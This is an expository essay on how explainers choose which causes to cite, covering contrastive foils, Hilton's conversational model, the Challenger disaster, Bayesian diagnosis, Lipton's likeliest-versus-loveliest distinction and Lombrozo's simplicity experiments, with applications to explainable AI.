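# Explaining to someone: what the listener needs and which causes an explainer should select

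## What it means to explain something to someone

An explanation, in the ordinary sense, is an answer to a question about why something happened. A driver asks why her car will not start, or a patient asks why his headaches came back, and somebody answers by naming a cause or two. Philosophers have long argued about what makes one fact explain another. Psychologists also asked what happens between the person who asks and the person who answers. Computer scientists met that question when they began working on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that builds explanations of AI systems' outputs, and some of them came to suspect that they were writing explanations for one another rather than for users.

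*Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) opens with a remark about grammar that the psychologist Denis Hilton made in 1990. The verb "to explain" has three places: "Someone explains something to someone." People can perceive a cause or work one out alone, but they explain it to somebody. The explainer is the person or system that gives the explanation. The explainee is the person who receives it, also called the listener, or the user when the explainer is an AI system.

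The explanations discussed here give the causes of particular events, such as why this car did not start, rather than general facts, such as why engines need a spark. A person can explain some things without citing causes, such as what she meant by a remark, but choosing what to mention is hardest when an event has many causes.

### Why-questions and foils

The computer scientist Tim Miller (2018) uses an imaginary program to illustrate the exchange in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer explainable AI (XAI). The program sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies by counting legs, eyes and wings and checking for a stinger and compound eyes. A user asks why it labelled one picture a spider instead of a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs, as spiders do, while beetles have six. The user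 asks why it counted eight legs instead of six, and it highlights the eight legs in the picture. The user then asks how it determined that spiders have eight legs, and it answers that almost every eight-legged animal in its training data was labelled a spider. The user points out that an octopus can also have eight legs and asks why the program didn't choose that label. It answers that its function is only to classify arthropods.

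Although Miller presents this exchange as idealised, each answer is short and leaves out a good deal. In Miller's table of features, a spider also has eight eyes and no wings, but neither fact comes up. The questions all concern one label, but answering them takes different kinds of information: a feature of the animal, how the leg-counter works, the history of the training, and what the program is for.

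In her opening question, the user asked why image J is a spider rather than a beetle, not just why it is a spider. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative that did not happen the foil, so a why-question has the form "why P rather than Q?". The foil determines what the explainer can leave out. Legs separate a spider from a beetle, but they don't explain why the program labelled a picture a fly rather than a beetle, because both have six. The explainer should cite the eyes instead, since in Miller's simplified scheme a fly has five and a beetle has two. Lipton turned this into a rule called the Difference Condition, under which the explainer should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

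People who ask why something happened usually don't state the foil. Someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may wonder why she didn't leave it shut, why she didn't open the window instead, or why she opened it rather than Michael doing so. "She was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door shut, but a bad one for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

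Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, gives the example of a student who asks why the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan. An explainer who takes the foil to be a conventional campaign will give the official justification, that an island-by-island war would have killed hundreds of thousands of people. An explainer who takes the foil to be North Korea in 1951 will say that in 1945 the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear from its enemy's allies. The war was a necessary condition of the bombing, but mentioning it answers neither question because there was a war in all of these scenarios.

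The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber hold that not every why-question has an implied foil. In their view, people sometimes ask a plain question out of curiosity, to see how a fact fits into the world, and the answer should be an unbroken causal story rather than a difference between the fact and a foil. That seems right for, say, a reader who wants to know how a war began. But the explainer still has to choose which causes to include, because even an unbroken story has to start somewhere and leave out its side branches.

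### Finding the causes and presenting them

Hilton divides explaining into two stages. In the first, hypothesis-generation, the explainer works out what caused the event. She gathers background facts and suspicious details, links them by some process, rejects incoherent versions, and keeps the one most likely to be true. In the second, explanation-tuning, she uses that diagnosis to answer someone's particular question. Besides being true, the answer has to be informative, relevant and clear to the person who asked. Hilton takes these requirements from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation.

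An explainer cannot complete the second stage by handing over everything she found in the first. In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) used a story of a few paragraphs about a Mr Jones, who dies when a truck hits his car on the way home. Its details include the route he took or the time he left work, a yellow traffic light, and a teenager driving the truck under the influence of drugs. Hilton later charted the story's causal structure, and by Miller's count the chart has more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident. The chart would not answer a widow who asked why her husband died, even though everything in it is true. A real accident has even more causes, since the story leaves out events such as the building of the road and the hiring of the driver. As Miller remarks, the causes of any physical event lead back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can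 explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops. For the same reason, he denies that displaying a program's causal chain on a screen explains its output. The display gives users material from which they may, with luck, build an explanation for themselves.

People do seem to judge the two stages separately. Hilton tested this with two stories from the decision researchers Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth. In one, a worker sues his employer over his lung cancer, and the cancer rate in the factory is nine times the rate in comparable industries. When participants learned that the man smoked heavily and that lung cancer ran in his family, they became less convinced that the factory had caused the disease, and they rated the explanation as less informative and less relevant. In the other story, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. When participants learned that the blow was part of a routine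 factory test, they still believed it had broken the watch, but they thought it a poorer explanation than before. In that setting, a fault in the glass becomes the cause worth mentioning. Hilton calls it discounting when people come to doubt a cause, and backgrounding when they still accept it but no longer find it worth citing. Each result rests on one short story, so the experiments establish that belief in a cause and the judged quality of the explanation can separate, but they don't establish how often this happens.

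### Three senses of "likely"

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, and all seven people aboard died. Hilton studied how the *New York Times* explained the disaster as the investigation went on. "Something about the booster rocket" was quite likely to be true but too vague to be useful, so the newspaper worked to narrow it down, towards the rubber seals in the joints of the boosters. It first reported cold weather as a possible cause because the blast of lift-off might have thrown ice against the shuttle's skin. Investigators discarded that idea, but the newspaper later reported the cold as a possible cause again because it makes rubber inflexible, so that a seal closes badly. With each step the explanation became more informative but also riskier, because a precise claim can be false in more ways than a vague one.

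Now take two answers that somebody might have given in the weeks after the accident. One is that a seal was faulty. The other is that there was oxygen in the atmosphere. As Miller presents the case, following Hilton, the oxygen was a known cause and the seal only a probable one, and yet the seal is plainly the better answer. (The chemistry is looser than the example needs, since the shuttle carried liquid oxygen of its own. Any certain and humdrum condition would do as well, for instance that the shuttle had taken off.)

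Giving the *likely* explanation here could mean citing the cause that probably did contribute, given the evidence. For a cause C, this probability is P(C contributed | evidence), and in February 1986 it was higher for the oxygen than for the seal failure. Giving the likely explanation could also mean citing a common kind of event, one with a high P(C) before anybody looks at this accident. The oxygen is again more probable, and by a wider margin, because it surrounds every launch, while seals seldom fail.

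But people also call a cause likely when it made the outcome probable, so that P(E | C) is high, where E is the explosion. This reverses the order, making the failed joint a likelier cause than the oxygen. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had gone up through the same oxygen without exploding, whereas hot gas escaping through a failed joint next to a tank full of hydrogen is likely to cause an explosion.

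Writers on explanation easily confuse these readings. Evidence that people like to cite rare causes does not show that they like improbable explanations, because a rare kind of event can be the near-certain cause of a particular accident once somebody has examined the wreckage. In June 1986 the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the destruction of the seals in a joint of the right solid rocket motor had caused the loss, and that the evidence pointed to no other part of the shuttle. The investigation did not change how common seal failures were, but it raised the probability that one had destroyed Challenger from fairly high to near certainty.

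### Four senses of "interesting"

If the seal is not a better explanation than the oxygen on grounds of probability, we could call it a more interesting one, but we would then need to examine the word "interesting" in the same way.

A cause may be interesting because it is unusual. In an example Hilton borrows from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, a train would not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, or if a rail had not been bent. If trains run at that speed and weight every day, people cite the bent rail. But what counts as unusual depends on the comparison. In the Challenger case, Miller treats the faulty seal as abnormal because most shuttles do not have one. Hilton also considers a listener who asks why Challenger exploded on this launch and not on others. The answer is then the cold weather rather than the seals, although both belong to the same causal account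 and are equally likely to be true.

A cause may instead be interesting because the listener did not know about it, which depends on her rather than on the event. Someone who has already heard about the cold morning learns more from hearing about the seals. A newcomer who hears only that it was cold may see no connection until somebody adds that the boosters had rubber seals and that cold rubber loses its flexibility. Stiff rubber is normal on a cold day, but this listener needs to be told about it.

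Usefulness is different again, since it depends on what the listener wants to do. An official deciding whether to launch can act on the fact about the weather, and an engineer can act on the fact about the seals. Hilton points out that the seals are still worth redesigning even when the cold better answers the question somebody asked.

Some people, especially scientists and philosophers, find an explanation interesting when it is simple or ties many facts together. The psychologists Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who had gained weight and was suffering from fatigue and nausea. Participants preferred pregnancy as an explanation to a combination of stopping exercise, mononucleosis and a stomach virus. Pregnancy is common, so a unifying explanation need not be unusual. People also take simplicity as a sign of truth, unlike novelty or usefulness. Lombrozo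 (2007), in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, found evidence that people assign a higher prior probability to explanations with fewer causes, and that they want disproportionate evidence before they will favour a more complex one.

### Inferring a cause and reporting one

The advice to give the most likely explanation makes most sense when nobody yet knows the cause. An investigator of the Challenger disaster in February 1986 who had to choose between the fuel tank and the booster seals needed to follow the evidence. The choice mattered because, as Hilton observes, people who no longer blame the fuel tank are unlikely to want to change its design.

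The advice to cite the most probable cause stops working once the causes are known. Kahneman and Tversky tell readers of the Mr Jones story that the truck driver had taken drugs, so readers do not have to guess. Every cause on Hilton's chart has a probability of one, or very nearly one, so the rule selects all thirty. Much the same is true of the seal and the oxygen after the Commission's report. An explainer could break the tie by using "likely" in another sense and citing the cause that made the outcome most probable. This is a reasonable proposal, but it is a different rule and needs its own defence. The reasons for wanting true explanations do not support it, since all the candidates are true.

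The disagreement over "likely" and "interesting" explanations therefore involves two questions. When inferring a cause, people disagree about whether an explanation's simplicity, or the understanding it would bring, is any evidence that it is true. When reporting causes, they disagree about which of the true ones are worth mentioning. Miller considers truth necessary for a good explanation, but not sufficient.

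In practice the stages overlap. Newspapers had to report on Challenger before anyone was certain what had caused the disaster, and weigh a safe, vague answer against a precise one that might turn out wrong. A listener's next question can also make the explainer look for causes she had not considered, as happens when the user of the arthropod program asks about its training. Finding causes is easy for that program because it works from a short list of features. The builders of a large neural network have no such list, and finding out what produced an output can be harder for them than deciding what to tell the user.

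Researchers have defended five views of what the explainer should do. One is to give the explanation that is most probably true. Lipton's work suggests another, to give the explanation that would bring the most understanding if it were true. Those who start from cases like the bent rail say the explainer should cite the unusual cause. Others say the explainer should supply whatever the listener lacks. Still others doubt that selecting is the explainer's job alone, and hold that explainer and listener should work out the explanation together.

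## The case for giving the most probable explanation

The first of these views begins with the duty to tell the truth. If someone asks why her server went down, a false answer can lead her to replace a part that works, even if she enjoys the answer for being short or surprising. Explainers can seldom check the truth directly, so they have to rely on evidence. Their best measure of whether a hypothesis is true is its probability given that evidence, so they should give the most probable explanation.

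People who hold this view can allow that some explanations are more satisfying than others. They deny that the satisfaction is evidence. Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, draws a comparison with prediction. It would be very convenient if doctors could predict diabetes, cancer and schizophrenia from a few genes, but the convenience is no reason to believe that they can, and in fact a very large number of genes each contribute a little. Woodward thinks the same of a hypothesis that would explain a great deal if it were true. The philosophers William Roche and Elliott Sober state the point as an equation. Let H be a hypothesis, O an observation, and EXPL the proposition that H would explain O if both were true. Then

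P(H | O and EXPL) = P(H | O)

Anyone who already knows O learns nothing more about whether H is true from being told that H would explain it. (Peter Lipton disagreed, and thought that the understanding an explanation would bring can be a guide to its truth.)

### The rule and a broken server

Bayes' theorem gives the probabilities. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

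The prior, P(H), is the probability of a candidate explanation H before the evidence E came in. The likelihood, P(E | H), is how probable the evidence would be if H were true. The explainer multiplies the two for each candidate, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. That sum equals P(E) as long as the candidates exclude one another and cover every way the evidence could have come about. This division, called normalising, gives posterior probabilities that add up to one. The explainer gives the candidate with the highest posterior probability.

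Suppose that a company's server fails one night, and that exactly one of three things made it fail.

| Cause | Prior | Probability of failure given the cause | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk fault | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.0180 | 48% |
| Power cut | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 25% |
| Overload | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 27% |

Over 10,000 such nights, there would be about 200 disk faults, 100 power cuts and 1,000 overloads. The server would go down in 180 of the disk faults, 95 of the power cuts and 100 of the overloads. Disk faults would therefore cause 180 of the 375 failures.

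"Likely" had three senses in the Challenger case, and here each applies to a different cause. The overload is the most common event (the highest prior), the power cut makes failure most probable (the highest likelihood), and the disk fault probably caused the failure (the highest posterior). Defenders of the rule have a good argument for preferring the posterior. It reflects the fact that the server failed, which the prior leaves out, and how rarely the power goes off, which the likelihood leaves out.

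The most probable explanation also changes sensibly as evidence comes in. If the electricity supplier's log rules out a power cut, the probability of a disk fault rises to about 64%. If the disk then passes its tests, only the overload remains, and the explainer should give that, however unlikely it seemed at first. Woodward calls this inference to the only explanation and thinks it fits scientific practice better than picking whichever hypothesis would explain best. On his reading, Darwin rejected divine creation because functionless traits refuted it, not because he judged it a poor explanation.

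The disk fault is the best single guess in the example, but at 48% it is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. An explainer who cares about truth above all should say so, or should give two candidates together. "A disk fault or an overload" has a probability of about 75%.

### Programs that return the most probable diagnosis

People have applied the rule most directly in computer diagnosis. Poole and Provan (2013), in *What is an Optimal Diagnosis?*, report that the medical systems MEDAS and INTERNIST, from the early 1980s, and the early work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl all define the best diagnosis as the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability.

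Pearl worked with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose nodes stand for variables, such as diseases and symptoms, and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Each node has a table of its probabilities given the values of the nodes that point to it. Once someone enters the symptoms, a program can compute the probability of each disease separately. It can also search for the most probable complete state, with every disease marked present or absent. Researchers call this the maximum a posteriori assignment or, when it covers every unobserved variable, the Most Probable Explanation.

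Designers still use the same arithmetic. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, a 2026 paper on interactive diagnosis, describes a program that keeps a probability for each of 49 diseases and updates them as findings come in. It gets its priors and likelihoods by counting how often each disease occurs in a set of past cases and how often each finding occurs with each disease. It smooths the counts so that a combination missing from the records does not get a probability of zero.

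### Mill, Lewis and Strevens on choosing among causes

The rule of giving the most probable explanation applies to rival hypotheses. John Stuart Mill pointed out in *A System of Logic* (1843) that the same effect can arise in several independent ways, and the server is an example. But the rule doesn't help an explainer choose among causes that are all known, as in the story of Mr Jones's accident. Some philosophers would reply that the choice among known causes is not a substantive one.

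Mill made the classic statement of this in the chapter *Of the Law of Universal Causation*. A man's foot slips on a ladder and he dies of the fall. People call the slip the cause and never mention his weight, although he would not have fallen without it. For Mill the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and he calls the way people pick one of them "capricious". They leave out the others because the listener takes them for granted or because they do not matter for the speaker's purpose. When a chairman's casting vote settles a decision, we may say that he caused everything that followed because we want to hold him responsible, even though his vote counted for no more than any other on the winning side.

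David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is "to provide some information about its causal history". In his example, an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner all contribute to a car crash. If one person blames the tyre, another the drink and a third the upbringing that made the driver reckless, he thinks they agree about the causal history and differ only over which part matters for some inquiry. Lewis calls the whole truth about that history the whole explanation. Nobody could know or convey all of it, so every actual explanation is partial, and having an explanation is a matter of degree.

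Lewis says an act of explaining can go badly because the information is false, there is too little of it, the listener already knows it, or it doesn't answer her question. But he says the same faults would spoil an account of the railways and trams of Melbourne, so he sees no special theory of how to explain to people. In his view, telling a listener that the CIA was behind some event when it was not has no merit at all, even if that is what she hopes to hear. Lewis also thinks we are right to favour hypotheses on which what happened was probable or followed simple laws, because they are more credible and we go by credibility when we seek the truth.

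Michael Strevens separates the facts from the telling even more sharply. In his book *Depth* (2008), quoted in Potochnik's *Scientific Explanation*, he holds that a set of causal facts explains a phenomenon, and that the acts we call explanations are attempts to pass on some of those facts. On his view, philosophers study habits of communication only to see the facts more clearly, as astronomers study the distortion of the atmosphere to see the stars better. Strevens does select among causes, but not for convenience. In a 2011 essay about the book, also titled *Depth*, he says that a good explanation leaves out details that affect how something happened but not whether it happened. For example, collisions between gas molecules make no difference to whether a gas obeys Boyle's law, which relates pressure to volume, so the explanation can ignore them even if nobody is listening. Convenience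 matters only afterwards, when a speaker decides how much of the remaining explanation to pass on.

None of the three proposed that explainers should cite the most probable cause, but supporters of this view take from them the idea that finding the true causes is the serious task and deciding which to mention is a courtesy.

### Vague answers and the choice of hypotheses

Poole and Provan observe that "it was a bird" can never be less probable than "it was a pigeon", because a pigeon is a kind of bird. Likewise, in the server example, "a disk fault or a power cut" has a posterior of about 73%, and "something went wrong" is certain. An explainer who only maximised probability would therefore give an explanation too vague to tell the listener anything.

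Restricting the rule to rivals at the same level of detail excludes the worst cases, such as choosing "something went wrong" over "the disk failed". But the most probable explanation can still depend on which hypotheses someone chooses to compare. In one of Poole and Provan's examples, a patient's symptoms suggest flu or, less probably, yellow fever. Suppose the probabilities are 90% and 10%. The doctor then also considers where the patient was two weeks ago, and divides the world into 100 equally probable places, of which Africa is one and the air above a particular floor tile is another. The flu hypothesis splits evenly into 100 versions of 0.9% each. If nine-tenths of the yellow fever probability falls on Africa, "yellow fever, and was in Africa" has a probability of 9%, ten times that of any version of flu, even though the doctor has learned nothing new about the patient.

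Another of their examples is a circuit in which current is flowing when it should not. Current can get through if gate *a* has shorted, or if gate *b* has shorted together with *c* or *d*. The prior probabilities of a short are 1.6% for *a*, 15% for *c*, and 10% each for *b* and *d*. An engineer who applies Bayes' theorem correctly can get three different answers, depending on what she compares. If she compares individual gates, *b* is the most likely to have shorted, at 63%, though *b* alone could not have let the current through. If she compares complete states of the circuit, the most probable, at 34%, is that *b* and *c* have shorted and the other two are sound. If she compares only the smallest sets of faults that would account for the current, the most probable is a short in *a*, at 41%.

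In *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014) try to improve the rule with a different probabilistic measure. They object that older methods either name one disease when several are present or give a verdict on every disease in the network, relevant or not. They rank explanations by a generalised Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true divided by its probability if the explanation is false. In the server example this gives about 45 for the disk fault, 34 for the power cut and 3 for the overload, so the disk fault still ranks first. The method lets a program compare short lists of causes with long ones and drop the irrelevant items. The Bayes factor can still favour a vague explanation, since "a disk fault or a power cut" would score about 89, but the method avoids that result by comparing only lists of definite causes.

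Poole and Provan themselves choose a diagnosis by asking what it is for. If the engineer gains a dollar for replacing a faulty gate and loses a dollar for replacing a sound one, only *b* is worth replacing. If she also faces a ten-dollar penalty for leaving a faulty gate in place, she should replace all four, even though the probabilities are the same. This seems to me the right kind of answer, but it gives up the idea that probability alone determines which explanation to choose.

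### How much of the history to report

When several causes are certain, defenders follow Lewis in replying that the explainer can start with any true part of the causal history and add more if the listener asks. Lewis compares explanatory information to treasure scattered over the sea bed by a shipwreck. Nobody will find all of it, but each coin is worth having, and how long to keep looking depends on how much one wants.

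Potochnik objects that the audience affects which causes an explanation should include, as well as how much it should say. Vampire bats that have fed well share blood with bats that have not. One biologist asks why they share, and wants to know what advantage sharing brings. The answer is that a hungry bat soon starves, so a bat that shares today gains when others share with it later. A second biologist asks the question in the same words, but wants to know whether the habit passes from one generation to the next by genes or by learning. Potochnik argues that merging the two answers would make a worse explanation for both biologists, because it would suggest to the first that the advantage of sharing depends on how bats inherit it. A follower of Lewis can reply that the merged account is still true, and that a careful speaker could prevent the misunderstanding. This reply preserves the claim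 about what the facts are, but it concedes that true statements can mislead, which gives an explainer a reason beyond courtesy to select causes to suit the listener.

Yuan and colleagues recall that MYCIN, an early medical program, diagnosed about as accurately as specialists or better, but physicians were still reluctant to use it, largely because it could not explain its advice clearly. Miller adds that quoting probabilities to people works less well than citing causes. Defenders of giving the most probable explanation can accept this, because an explainer can use probabilities to choose an explanation without quoting them.

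### Where the numbers come from

Few explainers have a table of priors, but the usual defence is that rough estimates are enough. In the server example, the disk fault remains more probable than the overload until its prior falls from 0.02 to about 0.011, so an engineer could be wrong about that prior by a factor of nearly two and still name the same cause.

In *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) tested the defence on networks for liver and bile diseases, the largest with 245 variables. They added random errors to the probabilities and measured how much probability the networks then gave to the correct diagnosis. Even at the mildest setting, an error of one standard deviation multiplied or divided the odds by ten, which could turn a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. Across 291,200 runs, performance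 fell only modestly until the harshest setting, where an error of one standard deviation changed the odds a thousandfold. At that setting, it dropped sharply if the errors were in the priors or in the chances of a finding appearing without any of the listed diseases.

This is good evidence that diagnosis does not need exact numbers, but it has two limitations. The researchers generated their test cases from the full network, so the diseases and the arrows were right by construction and only the numbers were wrong. They also scored averages, which can hide errors that matter to a patient, who gets only one report. They point out that if the true figure is 70%, a system that always reports 70% does no better on average than one that reports 100% half the time and 40% the other half.

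*Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) points out that a language model's figures give the probability of the text that might follow a prompt, whereas a diagnosis needs the probability of each state of the world given the evidence. A model may put one disease far ahead of the next, but *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) warns that such a lead shows a clear preference without showing that the preferred diagnosis is correct. A programmer also can't simply put the model's figures into Bayes' theorem. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that no formula gives the probability that a prompted model would write a particular case description if the patient had a given disease. It proposes Approximate Bayesian Computation, which replaces the missing formula with simulation. The program generates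 descriptions for each disease and checks which diseases tend to yield ones like the patient's. The resulting posterior is only as good as the model's simulation of how patients with each disease describe themselves.

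## The case for giving the explanation that brings most understanding

An explainer who is asked why opium puts people to sleep could answer that it has a sleep-inducing power. The answer is almost certainly true, but the listener learns almost nothing from it. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, uses this example to distinguish two senses in which an explanation can be the best. The likeliest explanation is the one most probably true given the evidence, while the loveliest is the one that would bring the most understanding if it were true. An account of how the molecules in opium act on the nervous system would be far lovelier, but an explainer who went by probability alone would have no reason to prefer it.

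Lipton was writing about how scientists find out what is true, not how to answer a listener. "Inference to the best explanation" is philosophers' term for reasoning from evidence to the hypothesis that would best explain it, as when a detective works out who committed a crime from fingerprints and bloodstains. Lipton argues that if "best" meant most likely, the phrase would be about as informative as saying that great chefs cook the tastiest meals, because it would leave out how scientists tell which hypothesis is most likely. He proposes that they use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. He limits this to competing hypotheses, and to cases where the best of them is good enough, since scientists sometimes reject every explanation on offer.

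### Loveliness as a guide to truth

Lipton considers an explanation lovelier if it covers more kinds of phenomena, covers them more precisely, describes a mechanism, ties together facts that seemed unrelated, or simplifies our picture of the world. It should also meet his Difference Condition by citing a cause that separates the fact from the foil.

His main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor who investigated childbed fever, an often fatal disease of women who had just given birth. Almost all the cases in his hospital were in the first of its two maternity wards. Neither an epidemic in the district nor anything else the wards had in common could explain that. Medical students examined women only in the first ward, and they came there straight from performing autopsies. Semmelweis inferred that the students were infecting the women. He had them disinfect their hands,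 and cases in the first ward fell sharply.

On Lipton's reading, Semmelweis believed this hypothesis because it would explain the contrast between the wards. Lipton admits that a critic can describe the same reasoning without mentioning explanation, as an application of Mill's method of difference, which compares cases where an effect occurs with similar cases where it does not. He replies that the hypotheses scientists judge most probable also tend to be the ones that would bring the most understanding, which would be a strange coincidence if scientists were not selecting for understanding. This is a fair argument about how scientists think, but Lipton recognises that whether they are right to think that way is a separate problem.

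The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that people would be wrong to favor a hypothesis because it explains well. As Lange (2020) recounts the objection in *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, Bayes' theorem already accounts for how much the evidence supports a hypothesis. Anyone who then raises the hypothesis's probability for explaining well could end up accepting a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Lipton and others answer that nobody has to raise it, because people rarely have the probabilities that the theorem requires and can use loveliness to estimate them.

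Dellsén's *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation* illustrates how this might work with a detective who finds a woman dead from a gunshot wound. Her brother reported the death, and there is no suicide note. The detective thinks it more probable that the brother shot her than that she shot herself, because murder explains the missing note and so, in Bayesian terms, has a higher likelihood. She also thinks it more probable than the brother hiring an assassin, which would explain the evidence just as well but has a lower prior, since hired killings are rare. She has ranked three hypotheses sensibly without calculating anything. Dellsén warns that she still does not know how probable the brother's guilt is, because the truth may be something she has not thought of. An explainer who chooses by loveliness can therefore call an explanation the best available without being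 entitled to call it probable.

### When more detail means less probability

*Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) argues that none of the usual explanatory virtues makes an explanation both lovelier (able to give more understanding) and more probable. Suppose someone asks a man why he is carrying red roses. The short answer is that he wants to surprise his girlfriend. The long answer is that he bought theatre tickets to surprise her, remembered on the way home that she loathes Euripides, could not get a refund, and had only enough cash left for the cheapest flowers in the shop. Gijsbers thinks the long answer explains the roses better, because a man who merely wanted to surprise his girlfriend might have bought a gold ring instead. But the long answer includes the short one, so it cannot be more probable.

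The same holds whenever an explainer adds a mechanism M to a cause C, because

P(C and M) = P(C) × P(M | C)

and the second factor is never greater than one. If there is a 60% chance that he wanted to surprise her, and a 10% chance of the rest of the story given that he did, the long answer has a probability of 6%.

Lipton can reply that he asks only about explanations that compete. The two answers about the roses are compatible, and a listener can accept both, just as a scientist can accept both the sleep-inducing power of opium and the chemistry behind it. When hypotheses do compete, the more precise one can be preferred. If a vague hypothesis gives the observed outcome a probability of 10% and a precise one gives it 90%, the observation favours the precise hypothesis by nine to one, which is enough to offset a prior up to nine times smaller. Critics will say that loveliness then adds nothing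 beyond the likelihood. The reply also helps only someone who is trying to find the cause. An explainer who already has an account she believes must still decide how much of the detail is worth the added risk of error.

Loveliness can also favour the wrong explanation. The Sun is about 400 times as wide as the Moon and about 400 times as far away, so they look almost the same size from Earth. Lange points out that a common cause would explain this better than coincidence would, but coincidence is better supported. He still counts explanatory quality as one kind of evidence among several. He also doubts that any list of features that make an explanation good applies everywhere. He thinks we have reason to expect a simple explanation of a fact if similar facts have had simple explanations.

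### Miller's two claims about probability

Miller applied the idea to explainable AI. One lesson he draws is that "likelihood is not everything", and he names three criteria he considers at least as important. An explanation should cite few causes (simplicity), account for many events (generality) and fit what the listener already believes (coherence). Unlike Lipton, he is concerned with answering someone's question.

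Miller makes two claims about probability that are easy to confuse. One is that the most probable explanation is not always the best, as with the oxygen in the Challenger case. The other is that people find statistics less satisfying than causes. In his example, a student who asks why she got only 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most of the class got about 50%. A reason why the whole class did badly would be better, and an explanation of what went wrong in her own paper would be better still. A program can choose a cause by its probability without quoting any figures, so evidence for one claim does not support the other.

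Colombo, Bucher and colleagues (2015), in *Explanatory Value and Probabilistic Reasoning*, ran two experiments that bear on these claims. In the first, 237 people read eight short reports of invented research on subjects such as coffee and blood pressure. In some reports one thing "causes" another, and in others it only "is associated with" it. The figures showed either a large difference between the groups studied, such as 48% against 13%, or a small one, such as 25% against 22%. Participants answered four questions on a seven-point scale, including whether the hypothesis was a good explanation of the results. Reports with a believable hypothesis averaged 5.3 with the causal wording and 4.7 without it. The size of the difference between groups barely mattered, with averages of 5.1 and 5.0.

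This fits Miller's claim that people respond to causes more than to statistics, although the support is indirect. All the reports gave statistics, whatever their wording, so nobody had to choose between a cause and a statistic. One of the four questions also asked directly whether there was a causal relation, and the word "causes" suggests the answer.

The other experiment concerned particular events and bears on the claim about the most probable explanation. Each of 671 students read one story. In one story, urn A holds 67% white balls and urn B holds only white balls. Somebody picks an urn and draws a white ball. The hypothesis that the urn was A has a posterior probability of about 18% if the chance of picking A was 25%, and about 67% if it was 75%. Students rated how well the hypothesis explained the white ball, made sense of it and gave its cause. Over this story and two others with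 the same numbers, the average rating was 3.0 out of 7 when the hypothesis was improbable and 3.1 when it was probable. The ratings did rise with how well the event fitted the hypothesis, from about 2 when the event counted strongly against it to about 4.7 when it counted strongly in favour.

Colombo and colleagues conclude that how good an explanation seems can differ from how probable it is. But the students also ignored the prior when they judged whether the hypothesis was probable, confirmed and true, giving averages of 2.9 and 3.2. They may have neglected base rates, as people often do. If so, the result has little to do with explanation in particular.

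### Cheryl's three symptoms

Miller relies on Read and Marcus-Newhall's study for evidence that people prefer simpler explanations. In the study, people preferred a single cause, pregnancy, to three separate causes as an explanation of the symptoms of a woman named Cheryl. They rated pregnancy higher whether they were asked how good or how probable the explanation was.

*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* identifies a problem with this study. Suppose that each of the four conditions has a probability of 10% and that they are independent. The chance that Cheryl has the other three together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so pregnancy is a hundred times as probable. It would still be more probable if it were fifty times rarer. Read and Marcus-Newhall had also asked participants how probable each separate cause was, and in every story they used, the product of the probabilities for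 the three causes was lower than the probability of the single cause. Their participants could therefore have been choosing the most probable explanation, with no special preference for simplicity.

### One alien disease or two

Lombrozo invented alien diseases to separate simplicity from probability. An alien has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes the sore minttels, a Humel infection always causes the spots, and nothing else causes either. Participants chose the most satisfying explanation from a list of every disease and every pair of diseases. When they had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome. Of these, 17% said that it was simpler, 39% that one disease was enough to account for the symptoms, and 39% that an alien was more likely to have one disease than two.

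That last reason is a good one if the diseases are equally rare. In the next experiment, Lombrozo told 144 participants, in eight groups of 18, how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Every group was told that 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, but the numbers for the other two diseases varied. At one extreme, 610 aliens had one and 620 had the other. If those two diseases were independent, about 504 aliens would have both, ten times as many as had the disease that causes both symptoms. Participants saw only the separate totals and had to work out the overlap themselves. A third experiment, with 108 people, replaced the totals with slides that showed which aliens had each disease.

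| Odds, one disease to two | Chose one disease (totals) | Chose one disease (slides) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 2 to 3 | 61% | not tested |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% |

Writers often summarise these results by saying that two diseases had to be about four times as probable as one before people would choose them. That figure comes from a curve Lombrozo fitted to the choices in the experiment with totals. It means that participants, as a group, chose as if one disease had started out about four times as probable as two, which is a prior of 79%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 2.3 to 6. The estimate from the slides was lower, a prior of 68%, or roughly two to one.

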